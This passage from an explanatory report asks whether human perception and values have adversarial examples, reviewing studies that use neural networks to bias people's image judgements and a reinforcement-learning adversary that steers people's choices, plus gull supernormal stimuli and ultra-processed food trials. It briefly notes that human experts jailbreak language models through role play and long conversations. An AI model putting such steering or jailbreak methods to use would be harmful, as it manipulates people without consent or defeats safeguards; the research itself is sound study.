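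Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several networks. For most test pictures, the nearest error they could find was roughly where a flat boundary would put it. In one case, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. For Madry's digit classifier, errors were farther away than the formula would suggest, because it resisted small changes but handled noise no better than an ordinary classifier.

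If a judge errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, a theorem shows that at least half of the copies are within 2.33*s* of an error, where *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem doesn't assume a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, and a flat boundary is the case where errors are typically farthest away. It applies to any judge that always gives the same answer to the same input, so it would cover a person labelling noisy photographs if people's answers were fixed. But it concerns the distance from noisy pictures, not from clean ones, and it doesn't give an attacker a way to find the errors.

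Other theorems make stronger claims. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses adversarial examples that result purely from the geometry of a problem, even for a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. If such results held generally, they would apply to human judges too. However, they rely on assumptions about how inputs are distributed, and real pictures seem to violate some of these assumptions.

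Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that each category of real pictures fills only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. When they put their estimates into one of the theorems, they got a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) also concludes that this kind of geometry isn't the main cause of the errors on the picture collections it examines.

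Yet attacks do get easier as pictures get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes. For one of the most robust networks, the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of seed photographs fell by 82% between the smallest size and the largest. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the pictures or the design of the networks causes this. If it's the design, the result may not apply to brains.

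### How far apart are two moral cases?

To apply Ford's result to value judgements, we would need to know what the input is, how many dimensions it has, and how to measure distance between inputs. These questions have standard answers for a photograph, but the input to a moral question might be the words that describe the case, everything the person sees and hears, or the mental model she builds from them.

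It makes a big difference whether we count the signals a person receives or the considerations they weigh. The senses deliver an enormous number of signals, so by that measure errors could be very close. But if a person reduces a case to three considerations, such as who gets hurt, who agreed and who promised what, the geometry gives no reason for alarm, because the nearest error is further away than typical noise. An attacker could still interfere with how the person reduces the case to those considerations, which is where Dai suspected the weakness might be.

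It is just as unclear how to measure the distance between two descriptions of a situation. "The patient agreed to the operation" and "the patient never agreed to the operation" differ by one word but call for very different verdicts on the surgeon, while a long paraphrase might change every word without changing the verdict. Rando and colleagues report a related problem with language models. Attacks on image classifiers usually have to stay close to an original picture, but attacks on language models have no agreed limit of this kind and nearly always allow any text.

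Ford and colleagues also assume that noise doesn't change the right answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example: the judge's new answer differs from its earlier one, is wrong for the altered input, or is wrong for the original input. The assumption helps to make these definitions agree, and they almost always do when the changes to a photograph are invisible. But someone who condemns the surgeon after reading "never agreed" has changed her answer, and her new answer is wrong for the original case but right for the altered one.

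Davis's readers had a similar argument about business plans. One thought that many categories we care about have no smooth boundary, since a tiny change to a plan can decide whether the business makes a profit. Another answered that even a complicated boundary exists and can be learned, but that standard methods may match it well on ordinary plans and badly on artificial ones. If moral boundaries are also jagged, then sensitivity to small details is often good judgement, so an experimenter would have to argue for each pair of cases that both deserve the same verdict.

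The geometry concerns errors near familiar inputs, so Ford's formula doesn't apply to Dai's example of shutting down a simulation full of sentient creatures, which is far from anything familiar. For such cases, the argument has to rely on the more general observation that learned judgement does badly on unfamiliar material.

### Does richer experience exempt people?

A limited range of situations almost certainly shaped human value judgement. None of our ancestors had to decide whether to copy a mind, for example. But the range is far wider than any classifier's. One of Davis's readers estimated that a person who saw 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day would take in nearly 9.5 billion frames in ten years, compared with about 10 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard training collection. People can also touch things, walk round them and look again, while the classifier receives only one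 still picture.

But most of those billions of frames are nearly identical to the one before, and a person can see a lot without having much moral experience. A child who misjudges the distance to a cup finds out at once, while someone who misjudges which career is worth having may find out after 20 years, or never. So rich experience is a better reason to trust our eyesight than our values.

A stronger reason to exempt people is that they can reason explicitly. They have built aeroplanes, cured infections and run central banks, although nothing in their ancestors' lives resembled these tasks. A simple image classifier can't stop and notice that a picture is odd. The reader who counted the frames also argued that people don't cope with new kinds of situations through their visual systems alone, since some of them come to understand a new subject by talking, thinking and experimenting, and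 then teach the others.

This weakens the third premise, which would be more plausible if human judgement consisted only of quick reactions. But reasoning has succeeded most clearly where mistakes lead to obvious failures, as when an aeroplane with badly designed wings doesn't fly. A society can reason its way to a false view about which creatures matter without any such failure revealing the mistake. Reasoning may still protect people from bad values, especially if they have time and honest people to talk to, but its success in designing aeroplanes is poor evidence that it does.

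### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose someone wants the best of many options and asks a judge to rate them. Each rating is the sum of two things:

rating = true merit + the judge's error.

Choosing the highest-rated option favours options with a lot of merit, but also options that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge overrates one option in 1,000 by enough to place it above every accurately rated option. If the options are independent, the chance that a set of *N* options contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

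| Options searched | Chance that the winner is a wildly overrated option |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The judge gets 999 out of 1,000 ratings right in every row, but the number of options the search goes through before it picks a winner changes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also explains why searches tend to pick unfamiliar options. If a judge is accurate on familiar options and erratic on strange ones, the highest-rated option will probably be a strange one.

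The result depends on the errors being huge. Suppose instead that merit and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the top-rated option's advantage in rating is then error, so it will be somewhat disappointing. But searching through more options still helps, because the best-rated of 10 has an average merit about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best-rated of 10,000 has about 2.7. Dai's worry therefore requires that people sometimes overrate things by much more than the real differences between good options. Fraud victims show that this can happen, but not how common it is.

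A long record of good judgement doesn't rule out such errors. Davis describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. Random tests almost never hit those points, but a search for errors can find them directly.

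Carlsmith draws a more reassuring lesson from image classifiers. They have adversarial examples that don't fool people, but they are still reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they learned from. He is writing about whether AI systems with strange motives could still behave safely, but the point applies to people too, since someone can have adversarial examples and meet few of them in a lifetime.

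Carlsmith contrasts recognising a cat in an unusual picture with creating the most cat-like picture possible. A roughly correct idea of a cat is enough for recognition, but small flaws in that idea matter more when creating the most cat-like picture. An image generator asked for such a picture produces something quite reasonable. A different test is to search for the picture that a network scores highest as a cat. Carlsmith leans towards this test, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. He thinks it is unclear what a similar search would find in humans.

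A manager might judge her colleagues' plans well but misjudge plans that a machine has picked from millions because they appeal to her. Carlsmith hopes that a judge who only has to reject unacceptable options needs less precision than one who has to find the best. This seems right when the options arrive more or less by chance, but he acknowledges that a system pushing hard towards a goal tends to find the nearest option that its constraints don't block.

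Without the calculation that produced the gibbon, an attacker looking for a picture that misleads a person could change one number in the picture at a time and see how her judgement changes. A picture with 150,528 numbers would need about that many trials. At one judgement every ten seconds for eight hours a day, this would take one person 52 days, and variation in her mood would hide the effect of each change.

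This is a serious obstacle to copying the panda attack, but attackers can mislead language models without calculating the best change. Rando and colleagues explain that such calculations are of little use against a language model, because text consists of separate words that can't be changed by tiny amounts. Automated searches of this kind did little better than random guessing. Human experts found stronger attacks by using role play, long conversations and the tricks that swindlers have long used on people. If skilled attackers can mislead a language model without precise calculations, a lack of such calculations won't protect people either.

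An attacker could also spread the trials across many people. A website with a million visitors a day could run 150,528 trials in under four hours. Because each answer would come from a different person, the search would mostly find inputs that work on people in general and miss those that work only on a particular person.

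## Can optimised inputs steer human perception and choice?

An attacker can also search for inputs that steer people by testing candidates on a neural network instead of on people. Real people then see only what the search finds. Researchers have tried this since 2018, first with pictures and later with simple games.

### Cats and dogs at a glance

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used two methods to help an attack on networks carry over to people. The researchers attacked ten networks at once, because a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool a judge the attacker has never tested. They also blurred the outer parts of each picture before the networks processed it, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on details people can't see. The attack could change each colour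 value by up to 32 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. People could notice these changes, which were far larger than the change of about one level made to the panda.

Thirty-eight people looked at each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. They then had about two seconds to press one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even on untouched pictures, so a small change to a picture can have a visible effect on their answers.

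Any pattern laid over a picture makes it harder to recognise, so extra errors alone wouldn't show that the attack had worked. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added each pattern to its picture upside down. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the animal, and it almost never changed the answers of two networks kept back for testing. People were less accurate with the original patterns than with the flipped ones, though the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the increase in errors at between 4 and 9 percentage points. The effect varied a good deal between people. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse with the original patterns, compared with about half expected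 by chance.

In another test, participants had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they saw an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance for all three pairs of labels. Poor picture quality could explain why people made errors, but not why those errors favoured the attacker's target. The bias was clear when people answered quickly and too small to detect when they answered slowly.

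Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people give the original picture when they have unlimited time to look. This standard works because the typical altered picture didn't fool people who had longer to look. But they point out that anyone hoping to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of right answers than people's own labels. Value judgements raise the same problem from the start.

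### Guessing what the machine saw

A year later, Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can make sense of pictures that were supposed to be meaningless to them. They took 48 of the patterned pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had bred, and asked 200 people to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. Participants choosing between the network's label and a random one picked the network's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The share was 90% when the instructions asked what the picture was and didn't mention a machine.

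Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that these percentages are easy to misread. With 48 labels, a guesser would match the network on about one picture in 48, so someone who matched it on two pictures and disagreed on the other 46 counted as agreeing with it. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass the same test. They then reanalysed the data to find how often the average participant gave the network's answer.

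| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures of static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess the wrong digit that a network saw | 89% | 16% | 11% |

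Average agreement is above chance in every row, but in the tasks with 48 labels nobody agreed with the network on most of the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures that look like the thing in the label, such as one of a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that the rest came from educated guesses, so they made guessing harder. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is easy to pick out from random alternatives. They instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also have a glowing orange curve. Across ten such pictures, agreement fell from 50% with random alternatives to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also made new pictures of static that two networks labelled confidently, and people matched them to their labels no better than chance. They then picked 20 pictures on which ten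 networks nearly always agreed. When the alternatives were similar-looking objects, a person agreed with a network only about 10% of the time.

A participant who says that an orange curve looks more like a volcano than a bagel hasn't made a mistake, so even strong agreement between people and networks wouldn't have shown that people have adversarial examples. The disagreements are more informative, because if ten networks can share an error that people don't make, an attacker can't assume that whatever fools machines will fool people.

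### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Few everyday decisions depend on a 63-millisecond glance. Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they wanted and used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. For example, people might see two altered copies of the same photograph of an omelette side by side and be asked which looked more like a cat. One copy contained a pattern designed to push networks towards "cat", and the other contained one designed to push them towards something else, such as "truck".

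On average, the 389 participants in this experiment chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the category in the question 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. When the researchers asked the same people about the other category, their answers to the same pairs shifted accordingly, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less damaged copy. Even a change of two levels had an effect. Participants chose the copy pushed towards the category in the question 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in designing the patterns chose it 85.3% of the time.

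In a second experiment, with 396 people, the alternative was a copy with the same pattern flipped from left to right, and the bias was again 5 to 7 points. In a third, both copies were of a real cat (or dog, bird or bottle), people chose the more typical one, and the bias was 3 to 5 points.

People shown one altered picture at a time made few errors in naming it, even at 16 levels, so it would be wrong to say that the patterns made anyone see a cat in an omelette. The patterns had an effect only when the photographs gave no other reason to choose, much as a menu's order might settle a diner's choice between two dishes she likes equally. Neither omelette is really more like a cat, so choosing either isn't an error.

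The experiment shows that people respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks, at strengths they would probably dismiss as noise. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population. If a million people each face one evenly balanced choice, a shift from 50% to 52% changes 20,000 of those choices. The researchers also found pictures that biased separate groups of participants in the same direction, as a universal input would, though some pictures had a much stronger effect than others.

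The design of the network also made some difference. When participants compared two attacks on the same picture, they chose the one made with a self-attention network over the one made with an older convolutional network 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Self-attention networks are a newer design that relies somewhat more on shape, and the patterns this one produced tended to follow the edges of objects. This suggests that a substitute network that processes pictures more as people do will produce stronger attacks on people.

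### Small changes with large effects

The strongest results on pictures come from networks hardened by adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used both hardened and ordinary networks to design changes to photographs. They then showed the pictures to 119 people recruited online and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt visual processing.

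Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change to a picture by squaring the change to each of its 150,528 numbers, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people recognise. A change of that size, spread evenly, would move every number by about 0.08, or 20 of 256 levels. This is between the largest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used and the one that Elsayed and colleagues used.

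At this length, changes designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With changes designed on a hardened network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues could also choose the new animal in advance, and people then named it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guesses. This also worked when the starting picture was a photograph from social media (55%) or pure noise (70%), although some of the pictures made from noise weren't convincing. Varying the display time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

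The search also ran without feedback from people, and one graphics processor could make 100 pictures in under five minutes. A trial-and-error search on one person would take the 52 days calculated earlier.

It isn't clear that these people made a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues counted every answer other than the original animal as an error. But attacks on hardened networks, unlike attacks on ordinary ones, tend to add features that people can recognise. If the search has in effect drawn a beak and feathers on a dog, someone who says "bird" may be describing the new picture correctly. The size of the change doesn't settle this, because a few well-placed lines can turn a drawing of one animal into a drawing of another. The standard that Elsayed and colleagues used would help. If people who could study the altered picture for as long as they liked still called it a dog, then those who said "bird"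 after a glance were wrong.

Experiments on monkeys had already suggested that hardened networks would make good substitutes. According to Gaziv and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared recording sites in the primate visual system with units in the matching layer of a hardened network, and found them about equally sensitive to tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image. The network could also predict which changes would affect a recording site unusually strongly. This shows that the weak points exist in living brains, although a change in the response of a few neurons doesn't necessarily change what the animal judges to be in the picture.

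Even hardened networks can only partly substitute for people. When Reznik and colleagues tested a network on the odd-looking pictures they had designed with it, it matched people's choices only about half the time, no better than chance, even on pictures where all ten participants agreed. The same networks matched people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed with other networks. So searching against one judge mostly finds errors specific to that judge.

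Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may also have weaknesses of their own. Experiments would rarely reveal these, because searching for them in one individual is so hard. If he is right, attacks through a substitute miss many of them. Gaziv and colleagues also say they don't know which of the effects they found are common to everybody.

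### Training an opponent on recorded choices

A picture attacks a single glance, but many of the decisions people care about come in a series, with each result affecting the next choice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a method for attacking decisions of this kind. It has three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a recurrent network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, so its prediction can depend on the person's whole history of choices and rewards.
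2. Stop training that network and let a second program, the adversary, play against it over and over. The adversary controls what the simulated person sees or wins, and it scores points whenever the simulated person does what the researchers want. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, it finds a strategy that scores well over the whole task.
3. Set the adversary against new people. It can use the recurrent network to keep track of each person's choices and decide what to do next.

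The adversary practised on a model because practising directly on people would have taken far too long. But the model has learned only from ordinary play, so its predictions could be wrong if the adversary pushes people into situations that the recorded players never faced. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this distribution shift problem by keeping the recurrent network small, with no more than ten units.

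### Twenty-five rewards on each side

In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. A smiley face meant that they had won a cent, and a sad face that they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary secretly set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. So someone who chose the same square every time would win 25 cents, whichever square it was.

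The recurrent network learned from the recorded choices of 484 people. The adversary then played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the network.

The adversary could do this because participants saw only whether the square they chose gave a reward. It could therefore use up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose the target and so miss them. Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times in 100. The table compares what she would see, on average, if the rewards were unrelated to her choices with what she would see if the adversary predicted every choice correctly.

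| | Target square | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Times chosen | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards seen if unrelated to her choices | 17.5 (25% of choices) | 7.5 (25% of choices) |
| Rewards seen if every prediction is correct | 25 (36% of choices) | 0 |

Real predictions are less accurate, but simulated games show the adversary working towards the bottom row. In one game, it started with a run of rewards on the target, then rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. When the player strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each failed attempt, when the player was unlikely to collect it.

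A participant in the bottom row would have good reason to prefer the target, since it is the only square that has ever paid her. She would be wrong to think it had more rewards, but that would be a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. She also wouldn't lose much. She would win 25 cents, the same as she could expect from tossing a coin before every choice, because a coin would collect half of the 50 rewards on average. The experiment shows much more clearly that the adversary could steer people than that it made them worse off.

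The attacks worked better on the kind of learner they were trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target option 73.4% of the time, but got the network trained on people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target option only 55.2% of the time.

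It isn't clear that machine learning steers people's choices better than human ingenuity does. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, held a competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice can shape behaviour better than psychological principles can. Entries had to draw people towards a target, which was one of two options with equal rewards. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the teams, attributes the team's success to the simple idea of making the target's rewards regular enough for people to notice a pattern. It reports that people chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry in the competition, which tested 3,521 people.

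AlphaGalileo's press release *Beyond intuition* names a different winner, a schedule based on a mathematical model of how people explore, follow trends and stick with earlier choices. But if the 69.8% figure is right, a human-designed pattern did about as well as the adversary, which reached 70%.

### Bad timing and misplaced trust

The second task has a clear definition of a mistake. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 shapes, 90% required a press. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a particular participant was doing.

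The recurrent network had learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, and they had made more of these mistaken presses as the task went on. The adversary accordingly placed more of the triangles towards the end. It didn't bunch them all together, which would probably have helped people by letting them concentrate for a short time. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order. (Both figures leave out anyone who made 32 errors or more.)

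Two extra errors in 350 is a small effect, but it is the cleanest result of the three. People made about 23% more mistakes even though the shapes and the right answers were the same. The adversary used one strategy for everybody, so this is also close to a test of a universal input. But we can't tell from the averages whether most people made slightly more errors or a few people made many more.

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could invest some of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which could return none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a partner that made random repayments. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a greedy partner has to repay enough to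 encourage investment while keeping enough to profit.

An adversary trained to earn as much as possible played against 209 people. It made large repayments at first, returning up to 75% of very small investments to encourage bigger ones. Then it cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random partner had.

The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the participant invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and gave back about a third, leaving both players with 20. With 155 people, this adversary produced a smaller earnings gap than either the random partner or the greedy adversary. The same method can therefore steer people, without their agreement, towards an outcome that many of them would think fair.

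An investor who trusted the greedy adversary for too long wrongly took its early generosity as a sign of what it would do later. Like the citizen who heard false figures about the tax, she would probably have chosen differently if she had known the facts, even if her views about money, fairness and everything else she valued had stayed the same.

### From labels and cents to values

Most of the people in these experiments were naming animals or playing games for cents. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus winnings in the games with rewards. Someone playing for so little has hardly any reason to work out what her opponent is doing. She might be more careful with her savings or her vote, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

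Biasing people's choices also doesn't necessarily change their preferences. The people choosing between squares presumably wanted to win money throughout, and the adversary changed only their beliefs about how to win it. To test whether they had come to like the target for its own sake, an experimenter could stop the rewards, explain the trick and let them choose again. If they still favoured the target a week later, that would be some evidence of a lasting change in preference, though not yet of value corruption.

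Dai suggested that people judge their mental models of situations. If so, errors of perception could still lead to errors of value. Elsayed and colleagues gave the example of altering a politician's photograph so that voters find the politician more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues raised the same possibility and said it remained an open question whether attacks could target such impressions.

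Researchers could test this without knowing how trustworthy the politician really is. They could train a network on people's ratings of faces, use it to alter new portraits very slightly, and ask other people to rate the results. For comparison, they could flip the same patterns, as in the experiments with cats and dogs. If two portraits that look the same reliably got different ratings, at least one rating would be wrong by the standard of consistency. The size of the difference would also matter, because a shift too small to change anyone's vote would be of little use to an attacker.

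Dezfouli and colleagues' method would be harder to apply to the strange situations that worry Dai most. It needs a record of many people's judgements, and nobody has a record of how people treat copied minds or simulated creatures. A model trained on ordinary moral choices might predict people's answers badly in the cases where their judgement is least reliable. To get round this when designing experiments, Dezfouli and colleagues propose testing the model's suggestions on people, retraining it on their responses and repeating. An attacker could do the same, but would have to keep going back to real people, who might notice what was happening.

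## Do evolved preferences and moral intuitions fail in unfamiliar situations?

Dai's worry depends on where people's values come from. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness, a fear of heights and an attachment to their own children, because ancestors who had these responses left more descendants. Over a person's life, learning adjusts these responses and adds new ones through reward, punishment, imitation and teaching.

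A situation is unfamiliar in evolutionary terms if our ancestors rarely met it, or if their response to it didn't affect how many children they left. It is unfamiliar in terms of individual learning if a person has met nothing like it, or has never found out how her choices turned out. A situation can be unfamiliar in one of these ways and not the other.

| | The person has met it often | The person has never met it |
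|---|---|---|
| Our ancestors met it often | An angry face | A first child |
| Our ancestors never met it | Motorway traffic | A copied mind |

Our ancestors never had to judge a gap between lorries at 100 kilometres an hour, but most drivers learn to do it well. So people won't necessarily misjudge a situation just because it is new to our species. Dai's argument is strongest for cases like the copied mind, which people have had no chance to adapt to through either evolution or learning.

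### The gull chick and the red rod

Biologists have studied such failures in animals since the 1940s. A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours to find out what made them peck.

In Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the red one, although textbooks report that red won. He later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to correct for it. Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate found the old data sheets at Leiden University and noticed that they didn't match the published accounts. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both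 ways with replicas of the models. Red came first when they showed all the patches equally often, but again failed to when they showed it more often than the others. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most, so Tinbergen was right that red would have won if he had shown the models equally often.

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. In the best-known example, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found in 1950 that gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks nothing like a gull's head. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, put about two hundred fake eggs in a gull colony. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls went to great lengths to retrieve a big rounded egg but had little interest in square ones. An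 unusual stimulus therefore works only if it differs from the natural one in particular ways.

In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested explanations for the rod's appeal. She found little support for Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that a crouching chick sees its parent's bill from below, so that the red patch looks long and thin. She found some evidence that the chicks were looking for food, since they preferred items that were thin, red or striped, as worms and small fish can be. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks called out to model heads but pecked at rods almost silently, as if the rods were food. But she couldn't rule out that the preference was a useless side effect of how the chick's nervous system works.

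If the chick's response is a side effect, it resembles the errors image classifiers make on pictures far from their training distribution. Selection acted only on how chicks responded to things they met, and left their responses to everything else to chance. Ross-Smith describes simple neural network models that develop hidden preferences of this kind, which nobody would discover without presenting the right stimulus.

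Learning can produce the same pattern. If an animal gets food for responding to one colour and nothing for responding to a slightly yellower one, it may respond most strongly to a colour it has never seen that is even less yellow than the rewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. A person who has learned that confident doctors are usually better than hesitant ones might similarly put the most trust in a doctor who is more confident than any good doctor would be.

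Tinbergen found his rod by trying out models, but natural selection can also produce inputs that exploit another animal's responses. Some researchers think a cuckoo chick's large, colourful mouth and intense begging stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do, though others dispute this. If the chick does have this effect, it is an adversarial example in this report's sense, because generations of selection kept whatever features got cuckoos fed.

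Experience corrects some of these responses. Ross-Smith found that newly hatched chicks pecked at a wide range of objects but quickly adjusted as they learned. A chick can learn within hours that a rod provides no food, but a cuckoo's foster parents get no such feedback before the cuckoo has flown away.

### Do people overeat because food is too good?

The popular account of human overeating is similar. Our ancestors had good reason to eat rich food whenever they found it, but the same appetite does harm in a supermarket, where rich food is always available. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a trait that was useful in the environment that shaped it causes harm in a new one. Manufacturers also test their recipes and keep the ones that sell, which tends to optimise the food for sales.

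*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) tested part of this account. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from refined ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on a diet in which ultra-processed food supplied about 80% of the calories and two weeks on a diet with none, in random order. Each diet offered about twice as many calories as they needed. The researchers matched the two diets for sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

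People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other diet. The difference in intake shrank over time, as people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 kilocalories less each day than the day before, but in the second week it was still 459 kilocalories a day.

Hall and colleagues mention the suggestion that manufacturers engineer ultra-processed foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties". If that meant the food tasted irresistible, we would expect people to like it more, but their ratings of how pleasant the two diets were differed by only about 5 points out of 100, which could be chance in a group of 20. They reported similar hunger and fullness on both diets, but ate about 17 more kilocalories a minute on the ultra-processed one. The ultra-processed food was softer and, excluding drinks, had about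 85% more calories per gram.

Eating speed seems to have a large effect on how much people eat. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two diets, both almost entirely ultra-processed. One consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly, and the other of foods that people eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the slow diet, although they liked the meals equally. The two diets differed in fat content, but the researchers found that this didn't explain the result. So texture alone can change how much people eat by almost as much as the difference Hall and colleagues found.

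The longest trial found milder effects. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, sent meals to the homes of 55 overweight adults in England, who spent eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost an average of 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. They rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower, and all ten people who dropped out partway through a diet were on the minimally processed one.

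Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects to describing that trial's result as overeating, since participants were losing weight on average. He adds that none of the trials comparing processed with unprocessed food isolates the effect of processing. In a Japanese trial, for example, nine men ate an extra 813.5 kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet, but that diet also contained much less fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* notes that no population eats the way Hall's participants did, with ultra-processed food making up four-fifths of one diet and none of the other. These objections limit what the trials show about the cause and about ordinary diets, but the finding remains that people given free choice ate far more of one set of foods than of another with similar nutrients.

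Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed Hall's data to see which parts of each meal people chose. On the unprocessed diet, people ate fewer calories but 57% more food by weight, excluding drinks. More than half of that food was low in calories, mostly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues think people were trading calories against vitamins and minerals, which they call "nutritional intelligence". They developed this explanation after the fact, from the same 20 people, so it needs an independent test. If it holds up, people choose fairly well among foods that resemble those humans evolved on, and less well among foods that don't. We would expect this pattern if a limited training distribution causes the poor choices.

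### A mistake about value, or a failure to act on one?

Someone who eats 500 extra kilocalories could be going wrong in several ways. She might wrongly think the pleasure is worth the extra weight. She might think it isn't worth it but give in to a craving. Or she might not notice that she is eating more.

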